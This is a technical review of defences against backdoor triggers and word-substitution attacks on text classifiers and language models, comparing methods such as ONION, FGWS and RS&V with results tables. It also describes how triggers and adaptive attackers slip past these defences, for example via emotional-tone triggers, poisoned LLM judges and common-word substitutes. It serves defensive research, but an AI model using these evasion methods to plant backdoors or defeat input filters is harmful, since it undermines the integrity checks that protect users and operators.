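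An odd word's suspicion score shrinks as the text gets longer, because the word has less effect on the text's perplexity. If a trigger has a negative log probability of 12, and the other words average 4 with or without it, the trigger scores about 27 in a 20-word text but about 3 in a 160-word text. A threshold that works for sentences will then miss triggers in full-length reviews. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not defend the full-length IMDB reviews at all. Chen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset and got a bypass rate of 13% for rare words on IMDB, so much of the problem may lie in the threshold.

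Later methods kept the idea of deleting words but changed the score. The 2023 attribution paper scores words by their contribution to the classifier's decision, and it lowered attack success by 48 points on average, four more than ONION in the same tests. Roh, Cheng and Fang (2022), in *MSDT*, kept leave-one-out scoring but replaced GPT-2 with BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Against static rare-word triggers that had worked every time, the results depended on the dataset:

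| Texts | Fall in attack success, ONION | Fall in attack success, MSDT | Loss of clean accuracy, ONION | Loss of clean accuracy, MSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.4 points | 79.5 points | 1.93 points | 0.04 points |
| News items | 47.7 points | 78.0 points | 0.44 points | 11.33 points |
| Encyclopedia entries | 42.3 points | 84.0 points | 1.00 points | 1.30 points |

On news items, MSDT stops far more attacks, but its loss of 11 points on clean text would be unacceptable in most services. The news comparison is also a little unfair to ONION, because its figures match those that Qi and colleagues got with a cautious, tuned threshold. MSDT is much slower because it scores each shortened text by hiding its tokens one at a time. A text of 20 tokens needs 380 passes, compared with 21 for ONION.

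### Triggers that leave no outlier word

Qi and colleagues warned that ONION would work poorly against triggers that are not insertions, such as a particular sentence structure. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) explains that a change in perplexity does not reveal such triggers. Attackers have since moved on to larger language models and found many more triggers of this kind.

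The widest recent comparison is in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The attacker supplies 1% of the data that someone else uses to fine-tune an open-weight model of about seven billion parameters, and has no other access. One of the triggers is a pair of ordinary adverbs inserted at random places, and the backdoor activates only if both are present. The paper's own attack uses emotional tone as the trigger. The attacker rewrites requests to sound hostile, cold, excited or humble, in different words each time. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger instead of its wording.

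| Trigger | Model and task | Success without ONION | Success with ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adverbs | Mistral, question types | 89.8% | 1.6% |
| Two adverbs | Llama 2, news topics | 96.7% | 25.8% |
| Two adverbs | Llama 2, question types | 97.6% | 48.8% |
| Sentence structure | Mistral, question types | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase stating the year | Llama 2, news topics | 100% | 100% |
| Emotional tone | Llama 2, news topics | 100% | 100% |
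| Input length | *MetaBackdoor*'s test model | 100% | 90.5% |

ONION can only find a word whose removal makes the rest of the text more fluent. A misplaced adverb is such a word, and deleting either of the two adverbs here also disarms the trigger. A grammatical phrase about the year or an angry request contains no such word. Liu and colleagues used ONION's scores as a detector, which flagged 51% of the news items with the adverbs, 5.7% of those with an emotional tone and 5.3% of the clean items. It was therefore hardly better than guessing for the emotional trigger.

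ONION's small effect on the length trigger was accidental. At its strictest setting, ONION cut the inputs from 100 tokens to 90 on average, which made some of them too short to set off the backdoor. Deleting words at random would presumably have had the same effect.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the loss of clean accuracy was about 0.2 points on news topics but reached 4.4 points on question types. Questions are short, and removing one word can change what is being asked.

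False alarms were far more common when Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, tested ONION on judges, language models that score other models' answers. Their attacker controlled the judge's training data and one of the competing models, and planted a trigger that earned that model's answers the top score. ONION flagged 93.75% of the answers with a rare-word trigger, for a bypass rate of about 6%, but it also flagged 82.5% of the clean answers. With a trigger based on biblical style, it flagged 81.25% of both triggered and clean answers. The length of the answers is one likely cause of the false alarms, since a single suspicious word is enough to flag a whole answer. Tong and colleagues also object in principle to editing the answers, because a judge is supposed to assess style and rewriting could lower an honest competitor's score.

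Rewriting the whole text might remove a trigger that has no outlier word. To check their attack, which is triggered by emotional requests, Liu and colleagues rewrote the requests in a neutral tone. The attack's success rate fell to zero, but they already knew which property to remove. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the attacker poisons the training data, and the trigger appears as natural text in the model's own earlier answers in a conversation. The attack's success rate on Mistral and Gemma stayed at or near 100% under almost all the defences tested, including ONION and translating the text into another language and back.

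### Replacing words to lower perplexity

Deleting words works poorly against word-substitution attacks because the swapped word often carries the meaning. If an attacker changes "sad" to "bleak" and the defence deletes "bleak", the classifier still lacks the evidence that "sad" provided. A defence can instead replace the word with whichever candidate makes the text most probable.

*Towards Trustworthy NLP* (Ge, Hu and Zhao, 2023) measured how much attacks raise perplexity before building a defence on it. The study generated 20,981 adversarial texts with five attacks on three classifiers and scored them with GPT-2. One attack, PWWS, swaps words for WordNet synonyms. Against BERT, it raised the average perplexity of film-review sentences from 317 to 793 and that of full IMDB reviews from 93 to 185. The perplexity of the unaltered sentences varied so much, with a standard deviation of 618, that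 a threshold would separate them badly from the altered ones. An editing defence doesn't need a threshold, because it only compares versions of the same text.

Their defence, UMPS, has two stages. The first deals with misspellings. It masks every word missing from its vocabulary, asks a language model for eight words that would fit the gap, and takes the one spelled most like the original, so that "flim" becomes "film". The second stage deals with swapped words:

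1. It estimates how strongly each word influences the classifier's decision and picks the top tenth, or one word in a short text.
2. It looks up WordNet synonyms for each of these words.
3. It puts each synonym into the sentence, measures the perplexity, and keeps the version with the lowest.

In one example, the second stage changed "heed" to "mind" and "creative" to "innovative", which restored the correct label. The aim is to produce a sentence that the classifier labels correctly, even if it differs from what the author wrote.

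The table gives BERT's accuracy under three attacks. Genetic swaps words using an evolutionary search, and TextBugger combines word swaps with misspellings. The attackers had at least query access to BERT, and Ge and colleagues describe no attempt to adapt an attack to UMPS.

| Attack | Film-review sentences, BERT alone | Film-review sentences, with UMPS | IMDB, BERT alone | IMDB, with UMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
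| None | 90.1% | 89.6% | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| Genetic | 25.0% | 80.3% | 14.9% | 84.1% |
| PWWS | 33.5% | 82.3% | 54.3% | 79.6% |
| TextBugger | 28.1% | 83.1% | 14.8% | 88.3% |

These are large gains for a loss of at most 1.7 points on clean text, and on the film-review sentences UMPS beat replacement guided by word frequency by six to seven points against the two pure word-swap attacks. But an attacker who knew the method could favour swaps that are already the most probable word in their synonym set, which the third step would leave in place. Ge and colleagues also call the defence independent of the model it protects. That is true of its training, but the first step of the second stage needs the classifier's gradients, so it would not work for a company that rents a classifier and sees only its answers.

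Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tried a similar idea on a different kind of text, the instruction that tells a language model what to do with each input. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Estimating the emotion". One bad instruction can spoil the answers to a whole set of inputs. The attacker could query the model and searched for the edits that lowered its accuracy most, but the search was not designed to evade a defence.

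Perplexity smoothing starts, like ONION, by deleting each word in turn and ranking the words by the change in perplexity. It masks the top-ranked word, has a language model propose replacements, keeps the few versions with the lowest perplexity, and repeats the process with the next word. Smoothing made the losses worse. The two models tested lost an average of 17.4% of their accuracy to word swaps without a defence and 18.2% with smoothing. For misspellings, the loss rose from 7.7% to 11.0%. Asking the model to repair the instruction, with a few examples to show how, reduced the losses to 13.0% for word swaps and 1.6% for misspellings.

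The difference from UMPS probably comes from the candidate replacements. UMPS replaces a suspicious word with one of its synonyms or, if the word is misspelled, with the candidate spelled most like it, so the replacement keeps some connection with the original. Perplexity smoothing hides the word before generating replacements and selects them only for low perplexity, so a replacement can be fluent and still reverse the meaning.

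## Frequency-guided substitution: replacing rare words with common synonyms

UMPS runs a language model on every candidate synonym. Picking the most common synonym takes less computation because it needs only a table of word counts. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) built a detector on this rule in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, after noticing that word-substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones.

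### Where the rare words come from

Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on full IMDB reviews and on SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. They counted how often each replaced word and its substitute occurred in the classifier's training text. They report the average natural logarithm of these counts, and the table converts those averages back to typical counts.

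| Texts and attack | Replaced word | Substitute | Substitute, if it occurs in the training text at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, random synonyms | 2,000 | 30 | 80 |
| IMDB, Genetic | 670 | 40 | 55 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 990 | 80 | 150 |
| SST-2, random synonyms | 220 | 8 | 55 |
| SST-2, Genetic | 80 | 7 | 37 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 120 | 18 | 55 |

On IMDB, the typical word that PWWS replaced was about 12 times as common in the training text as its substitute. Excluding substitutes that never occur in that text reduces the ratio to nearly seven. On SST-2, the same exclusion reduces it from about seven to two, so the gap there is largely due to words the classifier has never seen.

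The random swaps, which replace random words with random WordNet synonyms and are not designed to fool the classifier, have the widest gaps. The rarity therefore seems to come mostly from the synonym lists and not from how the attacks choose words. Running text consists mainly of common words, while a dictionary lists rare synonyms alongside common ones, so almost any swap is likely to replace a common word with a rare one.

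### How FGWS decides

The detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), works in four steps:

1. Classify the text as received, and note the label and the confidence in it.
2. Select every word whose frequency in the training text is below a threshold.
3. For each selected word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a word-embedding space. Replace the word with the most frequent of these, provided that this is more frequent than the word itself.
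4. Classify the edited text, and flag the input if confidence in the first label has fallen by more than a set amount.

If $X$ is the received text, $X'$ the edited text and $y$ the label the classifier gave to $X$, FGWS flags the input when

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

where $f(X)_y$ is the classifier's confidence in label $y$ and $\gamma$ is the set amount.

RoBERTa rated the SST-2 sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", each a synonym in the wrong sense, and RoBERTa then rated the sentence negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back, which restored the 99.9% positive rating and lowered confidence in "negative" from 56.3% to 0.1%. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) sets $\gamma$ to 5 percentage points in a later test of FGWS, and at that threshold a drop of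 56 points is easily enough to flag the sentence.

FGWS can undo an attack's effect without recovering the original word. In another sentence, the Genetic attack changed "bothersome" to "galling", which made the rating positive. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the rating became negative again.

Mozes and colleagues chose the frequency threshold by trying eleven values on separate texts that they had attacked with WordNet synonyms. They set $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the harmless texts in that set. FGWS was therefore tuned on an attack much like PWWS, which also takes its synonyms from WordNet. The original word is also more likely to be among the defender's candidates when the attack and the defence share a synonym source.

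FGWS runs the classifier twice per text, and the rest of its work is looking up words. Zhu and colleagues timed it at 78.3 seconds for 2,444 news items, against 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone. Two classifier runs account for about 18 of those 78.3 seconds, so the substitutions probably took most of the time, and a faster implementation might shorten them.

### Results on RoBERTa

The attackers could query RoBERTa for its confidence scores but did not account for FGWS when preparing their texts. Without an attack, RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.4% on IMDB and 94.9% on SST-2. "Strongest synonym" in the table is a simple attack that replaces randomly chosen words with the WordNet synonyms that most degrade the classifier's predictions.

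| Texts and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after substitution | Successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, random synonyms | 87.3% | 91.0% | 83.5% |
| IMDB, strongest synonym | 41.5% | 85.9% | 92.0% |
| IMDB, Genetic | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| SST-2, random synonyms | 87.2% | 90.0% | 61.3% |
| SST-2, strongest synonym | 68.9% | 84.8% | 74.7% |
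| SST-2, Genetic | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% |

The false-positive rate was 9.3% on IMDB and 11.4% on SST-2. DISP, a detector that uses two trained BERT models, had similar false-positive rates but caught only 66.2% of the PWWS attacks on IMDB and 59.6% on SST-2.

PWWS succeeded in roughly 56% of its attempts on IMDB, and 24% of those successes passed FGWS. Rejecting every flagged text would therefore reduce the attacker's success rate to about 13%. For the Genetic attack on SST-2, the rate would still be about 25%. Judging by the frequency figures, detection is probably weaker on SST-2 because its training text is smaller, so harmless words are often rare too and the attacker's words stand out less.

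A 9% false-positive rate matches that of Jain and colleagues' windowed perplexity filter and is just as hard to tolerate when attacks are rare. Mozes and colleagues also tested stricter settings, with target false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. Depending on the setting and the attack, FGWS caught between 34% and 90% of the attacks on IMDB and between 32% and 67% on SST-2.

An operator could instead use the edited text for every input and reject nothing. On clean text, this lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2. For two older kinds of network, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.0 point to a loss of 2.9 points.

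FGWS makes some bad edits despite these small averages. In a favourable review that said "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd", it replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree", "consolation" with "win" and "munich" with "germany". RoBERTa's rating went from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative, and FGWS flagged an honest review. None of the three replacements is a synonym, so they probably came from the embedding space. Choosing the most frequent candidate makes this worse because it ignores how well the candidate fits the sentence.

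To see whether frequency mattered, Mozes and colleagues also tested a cruder method on the older networks. It replaced only words missing from the training text, each with a random related word. Under PWWS on IMDB, one network's accuracy rose from 10.2% to 27.4% with this method and to 70.2% with FGWS. FGWS also replaces rare words that do occur in the training text, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing the most common synonym.

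### Attacks that FGWS detects less well

Other groups have since had similar results against PWWS. Rusert tested FGWS on 14 combinations of classifier and dataset, with equal numbers of attacked and harmless texts. FGWS classified between 82% and 92% of the texts correctly in 13 combinations and 63% in the other. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) ran five static attacks on BERT. Substitution raised BERT's average accuracy from 14.6% to 82.0% on IMDB and from 15.5% to 63.8% on questions sorted by topic.

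Zhu and colleagues compared FGWS with a plain perplexity score from GPT-2. Their attackers could query BERT but did not account for the detectors. Each detector had a false-positive rate of 10%. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across three datasets.

| Attack | Perplexity | FGWS |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 33–66% | 88–91% |
| TextFooler | 40–70% | 82–85% |
| TextFooler with stricter fluency rules | 14–31% | 64–80% |
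| BAE | 18–24% | 62–65% |

FGWS did better than perplexity throughout, though Zhu and colleagues' detector caught at least 96% of attacks in every case. BAE uses a language model to generate replacement words that fit the gap. More than a third of its attacks passed FGWS, and Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to attacks that do not depend on rare words.

The average frequency gap between original words and their substitutes can't fully explain why FGWS struggles to detect BAE. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) found a wider average gap on IMDB for BAE than for the Genetic attack, which FGWS detects fairly well. But BAE's gaps varied much more, so many of its substitutes must have been more common than the words they replaced. Its substitutes were also much further in meaning from the originals. If a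 substitute is not a synonym of the original word, looking up its synonyms is unlikely to recover the original.

FGWS does not cover misspellings, because a misspelled word usually has no entry in a synonym list. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore did not test FGWS against two attacks that alter characters.

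### One code for each cluster of synonyms

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), which replaces all the words in a cluster of synonyms with one shared code before the text reaches the classifier. If "movie", "film" and "flick" share the code "movie", the classifier receives "movie" whichever of them the attacker writes, so swapping one for another has no effect.

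To build the clusters, Wang and colleagues go through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least. They give each word without a code the code of its closest synonym that has one, or make the word its own code if no synonym does. They then assign the same code to any of the word's synonyms that still lack one. A word's synonyms are up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in a counter-fitted embedding space. The classifier trains on encoded text from the start, and at prediction time each word needs one look-up before a single forward pass.

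SEM takes less compute to run than FGWS, which needs two passes, but a company can't add SEM to a classifier that it rents or can't retrain. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020), which proposes a rival method, criticises SEM's extra encoding stage before training and its fixed set of substitutions.

The attacks in Wang and colleagues' test could query the classifier with SEM in place, but they had not been adapted to bypass it. The table gives BERT's accuracy. Accuracy under attack was measured on 200 texts per dataset.

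| Texts | Clean, without SEM | Clean, with SEM | PWWS, without SEM | PWWS, with SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 89.3% |
| News topics | 94.6% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 88.5% |
| Question topics | 77.7% | 76.2% | 34.3% | 66.8% |

With SEM in place, BERT's accuracy was almost the same under two other attacks as under PWWS. On IMDB, each of the three attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. This is much better than FGWS's result on RoBERTa, but Wang and colleagues built the synonym sets for all their methods from the same counter-fitted vectors. If the attacker's synonym list matches the defender's clusters, most swaps stay inside a cluster and have no effect. An attack such as BAE, which gets its words from another source, would presumably cross cluster boundaries more often.

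Even when the attack and the defence use the same source of synonyms, some synonyms end up with different codes. Suppose four words, A, B, C and D, lie in a row in the embedding space, each 0.4 from the next, and A and D are the most frequent. The defence encodes B as A and C as D. B and C are close enough to count as synonyms, but an attacker who replaces B with C changes the classifier's input from A to D.

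Widening the clusters would remove this boundary but create others further out, and it would merge words that differ in meaning. Wang and colleagues tried distances from 0 to 1.2 on IMDB, and accuracy under attack peaked at 0.5. SEM protected the classifiers much less when words were ordered randomly rather than by frequency, but it still did better than no defence.

Merging words also discards distinctions that an honest writer may have intended. Wang and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because replacing 10% of the words in news items with arbitrary ones lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by only 2.4 points. But news is an easy case, because a football report contains dozens of words that indicate its topic, while a film review's verdict may depend on one adjective. SEM indeed lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text more on IMDB (2.8 points) than on news (0.5 points).

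### When the attacker keeps to common words

FGWS applies the same rule to every text and leaves words above its frequency threshold alone, so an attacker who knows the rule can choose substitutes that it won't replace. Some static attacks already evade FGWS this way by accident. In one IMDB review, the Genetic attack changed "old" to "ancient", which was enough to turn the rating from negative to positive. "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training reviews, compared with about 3,100 for "old", but FGWS left the review unchanged, presumably because 160 was above its threshold.

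Mozes and colleagues saw this risk and tried restricting the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the words they replace. They report, without figures, that this weakened the attacks substantially because few candidates remained. The result is preliminary and probably overstates the attacker's difficulty. A substitute passes FGWS if it is common enough to stay above the threshold, as "ancient" was, even if it is rarer than the original. This gives attackers more candidates than the restriction allowed. When Wang, Xiong and He let the attacks query the detector as well, FGWS kept only 43% to 51% accuracy.

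People also seem able to find effective substitutes without using rare words. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin analysed 170 IMDB reviews altered by 43 crowdworkers, who could see RoBERTa's predictions and which words influenced them most. The crowdworkers had not been told to avoid rare words, but the words they replaced were typically about 1.8 times as common as the substitutes, compared with 4.5 to 12 times for four automated attacks. The frequency gap between original and substitute was no wider in successful attempts. The crowdworkers needed about 11 queries per review.

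An attacker can also make FGWS raise false alarms. Rusert's attack, which can query both the classifier and FGWS, alters harmless texts so that the classifier still labels them correctly but FGWS flags between 41% and 80% of them.

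## Randomized Substitution and Vote: many random synonym versions of one input

FGWS always makes the same edits to the same text, so an attacker can plan around them. Random edits are harder to plan for, as *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021) argues. The defence in that paper replaces rare words, and some others picked at random, with random common synonyms. Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V), which Wang, Xiong and He proposed the same year, makes many random versions of each text and combines the classifier's answers.

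### Random synonyms without a vote

An earlier method, Random Substitution Encoding (RSE), uses random synonyms during both training and prediction. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* describes how each round of training replaces a random share of the words in every text with random synonyms and keeps the label, so the classifier learns to give the same answer to different wordings of a text. At prediction time, RSE classifies a single random version of the incoming text.

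The attackers in the RSE tests could query the defended classifier without limit. With RSE, a small convolutional network (an older and simpler kind of classifier than BERT) kept 81.2% accuracy on IMDB reviews under the PWWS attack, compared with 13.5% after ordinary training. On Yahoo! Answers, where the task is to sort questions into ten topics, it kept 62.6% instead of 28.8%. PWWS succeeded against the defended network in about 8% of attempts on IMDB and 11% on Yahoo! Answers.

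RS&V makes many random synonym versions of an input instead of one, and flags the input if the classifier's combined result for those versions differs from its label for the original. It needs no retraining, so a company can add it to a classifier already in use, provided the classifier returns scores.

### Why random synonyms undo an attack

A word-substitution attack chooses each swap based on the swaps it has already made. Wang, Xiong and He argue that the substituted words therefore work in combination, and that changing some of them can undo the attack. They tested this on 1,000 short news items from the AG's News collection that a small convolutional network had classified correctly. They attacked the items with TextFooler, then blanked out random words in both the original and attacked versions. With 40% of the words blanked, the network still classified over 90% of the original items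 and about half of the attacked ones correctly. Replacing words with random synonyms instead of blanks gave better results on both.

This shows that the attacked texts are fragile, but not that the interaction between words is the reason. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so many of its texts are just past the boundary between two labels, and almost any change can push them back. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, cite this closeness to the boundary as a reason to expect randomization to work. If they are right, an attacker could make a text harder to disrupt by continuing to swap words after the label changes.

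### The algorithm

RS&V handles each text as follows:

1. Classify the text as received and note the label.
2. Exclude very common words, such as "a" and "the", from replacement.
3. Pick a random share of the eligible words, set at 60% for news items and questions and 80% for IMDB reviews.
4. Replace each picked word with a random member of its synonym set, which combines WordNet synonyms with up to six neighbours from a counter-fitted embedding space.
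5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, starting from the received text each time, until there are *k* altered copies.
6. Run the copies through the classifier, add up the scores for each label, and take the label with the highest total.
7. Flag the input if this label differs from the one in step 1, and return the voted label as a correction.

In symbols, if $f(x)_y$ is the classifier's raw score for label $y$ and $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the copies, RS&V flags the text $x$ when

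$$\arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i)_y \;\neq\; \arg\max_y f(x)_y$$

The vote adds the classifier's scores, so a copy it classifies confidently counts for more than one it is undecided about. If "sport" scores 1 point higher than "business" on each of three copies, and "business" scores 4 points higher than "sport" on each of two, "business" wins.

Unlike FGWS, RS&V has no confidence threshold to set. It returns the voted label whether or not it flags the text, so the flag matters only to an operator who wants to reject or log suspicious inputs.

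Wang, Xiong and He illustrate the method with a news item about a security flaw in web browsers. TextFooler had replaced about nine words, including "features" with "hallmarks" and "flaw" with "weakness", which changed the network's label from science and technology to world news. Each of the three altered copies they print changes two to four of the attacker's words. The copies also contain new mistakes, such as "blue users at risk" for "puts users at risk". The vote still gave the right label with 93.6% confidence, compared with 61.5% after FGWS's edits.

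Mistakes like "blue" differ from copy to copy, so with enough copies they largely cancel out in the sum. On AG's News under TextFooler, accuracy was lowest with one copy, rose steeply as copies were added, and levelled off from about ten. Wang, Xiong and He used 25 throughout, which they describe only as a large value. Including the original text, this takes 26 forward passes per input, compared with 11 for ten copies. They tested different numbers of copies only on the small network and short news items, so ten may not be enough elsewhere.

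### Results against static attackers

The table averages accuracy over five static attacks: Genetic, PWWS, TextFooler, PSO and HLA. PSO searches for word combinations with a swarm algorithm, and HLA uses only the classifier's labels.

| Texts and classifier | Clean, no defence | Clean, RS&V | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, DISP | Attacked, FGWS | Attacked, RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, small network | 92.1% | 91.3% | 36.8% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 86.0% |
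| AG's News, BERT | 94.9% | 94.6% | 65.2% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 91.7% |
| IMDB, small network | 87.2% | 86.3% | 5.7% | 49.3% | 68.9% | 80.3% |
| IMDB, BERT | 91.9% | 92.1% | 14.6% | 66.6% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, small network | 69.5% | 69.3% | 4.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 62.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 76.7% | 75.8% | 15.5% | 52.4% | 63.8% | 69.5% |

(For BERT on AG's News, the paper prints an average of 92.8% for RS&V, but its five separate figures average 91.7%.)

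Going by these accuracies, RS&V cut the attacks' success rate from 31–94% to 3–10% and lowered accuracy on clean text by at most 0.9 points. It beat FGWS by 3 to 7 points with BERT and by 9 to 17 points with the small network. DISP, the detector built on two BERT models, came last in every row. FGWS probably does worse than RS&V because it edits only rare words, while RS&V can replace any word outside the excluded group.

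Several of the attacks take their synonyms from the same sources as RS&V, which could make the defence look more effective than it is. PSO is a useful check because it uses a different kind of dictionary, which breaks words down into units of meaning. RS&V did about as well against PSO as against the other attacks.

### When the attackers can query the defence

Wang, Xiong and He then let the same five attacks query the detector along with the classifier, but only for the small network on AG's News. They left out DISP because its extra models made the attacks too computationally demanding. The table compares the resulting accuracies with the static ones.

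| Attack | No defence | FGWS, static | FGWS, queried | RS&V, static | RS&V, queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| PSO | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

(The undefended figure for TextFooler is 24.8% in the paper's static results and 34.8% in its adaptive results. The printed average over the five attacks fits only 24.8%, so the other is probably a misprint.)

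FGWS lost 27 to 34 points once attackers could query it, while RS&V lost at most 3.7. Attacks succeeded against FGWS in roughly 44% to 53% of attempts and against RS&V in 2% to 11%.

In the last row of the table, however, HLA did slightly worse against RS&V when it could query the defence than when it could not. Extra access shouldn't hurt an attacker, who can always ignore the replies and submit the static text. The 1.3-point gap may be chance, or RS&V's replies may have misled the attack. Each query gets fresh random copies, and Wang, Xiong and He similarly conjecture that this uncertainty makes it harder for the attacker's search to find good swaps, but they do not test this.

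If random synonyms remove the effect of nearly all word swaps, a better search won't help the attacker much. But if they mainly disrupt the search, effective adversarial texts still exist, and an attacker who searches longer may find them.

### How randomness misleads a search

TextFooler first ranks the words of a text by importance. It removes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls:

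$$I_w = f(x)_y - f(x_{-w})_y$$

Here $x_{-w}$ is the text without word $w$. If a defence's output is partly random, each difference contains noise, and the attack may swap the wrong words.

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvFooler, a defence based on this effect alone. It leaves the words unchanged and adds small random numbers to the classifier's internal values. Hoang and colleagues show that the noisy importance score is then approximately normally distributed around the true one. Suppose two words have true scores of 0.10 and 0.05, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The attack then ranks them in the wrong order 36% of the time. Averaging 25 measurements of each score reduces the error rate to 4%.

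According to their analysis, small noise doesn't change the classifier's average prediction, so a text that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one. Yet AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 11.9% to 49.1% when Hoang and colleagues attacked the defended model directly with TextFooler. The attack's success rate fell from 87% to 47%, and its average number of queries rose from 439 to 2,759. A defence can therefore gain 37 points in this kind of test mainly by disrupting the attack's search. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could recover roughly the original importance scores by averaging many queries, and that they did not test such an attack.

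Noise can also explain HLA's result. This type of attack starts from a text that the classifier mislabels and moves it back towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. If the classifier gives a wrong label by chance, the attack can go too far and end with a text that the classifier usually labels correctly.

Random synonyms can also disrupt an attack's search for words that fool the classifier. Wang, Bao and colleagues replaced a random 25% of the words in film-review sentences before BERT classified them, using a single altered version of each sentence and no vote. They compared this with translating the sentence into another language and back. They tested each defence first on adversarial texts that had already been generated, then against attacks that could query the defence. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

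| Attack | No defence | Random synonyms, finished texts | Random synonyms, queried | Back-translation, finished texts | Back-translation, queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 36.2% | 59.6% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 36.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8% | 35.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 8.5% |

BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose the substitute words. Against random synonyms, the attacks did 15 and 33 points worse when they could query the defence than when they used finished texts. Back-translation looked better against finished texts, but its benefit disappeared once the attackers could query it. Wang, Bao and colleagues attribute this to the translation model, which is a neural network that an attack can also fool.

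### How much of RS&V's result is confusion?

Confusing the attacker can't explain the static results, because those attackers received no replies from RS&V. The random synonyms must have undone the swaps in most of those texts. Voting also makes RS&V less confusing to attackers who query it. If the copies' scores vary independently, the average of 25 has a fifth of the noise of a single copy, so an attacker gets steadier feedback than from one random version.

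Hoang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They removed the vote and the special training from two other randomized defences, one of them SAFER, a synonym-voting method with a mathematical guarantee. Both defences then did worse under attack, even though their outputs had become noisier.

This evidence suggests that RS&V's accuracy comes mostly from undoing the attacker's swaps. It doesn't show how many adversarial texts could survive the vote, because the static attackers never looked for such texts and the querying attackers may have searched badly.

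One way to check this is to remove the randomness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) did this for several randomized defences, found that the deterministic versions were no less robust, and concluded that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust defence. For RS&V, a tester could fix the random choices so that the same text always produces the same 25 copies, and rerun the five attacks. If accuracy stayed above 80%, confusion could not be the main reason. Wang, Xiong and He report no such test.

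Fresh randomness also lets an attacker resubmit a borderline text until it happens to beat the vote.

### Attackers who adapt to the randomness

Wang, Xiong and He did not test an attacker who averages over repeated queries. Wang, Bao and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who made five random variants of each candidate text and averaged the scores, but they tested it against their own defence. That defence uses a trained detector to pick out suspicious texts and replaces 25% of the words in those texts at random, once. They had also trained the classifier on randomized texts.

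Averaging did not help the attacks much, lowering accuracy by 1.9 to 7.4 points across four datasets and two attacks. The largest drop was for BERT-Attack on film-review sentences, where accuracy fell from 60.5% to 53.1% and the attack's success rate rose from about 30% to 39%. On IMDB, TextFooler's success rate rose only from about 3% to 5%.

Wang, Bao and colleagues explain why averaging breaks randomized defences more easily for images than for text. Image attacks follow a gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes do most damage, and averaging recovers that direction. Text attacks try combinations from a finite list of synonyms. Averaging can reveal which combinations still work after random changes, but an attacker with a limited number of queries may find few of them.

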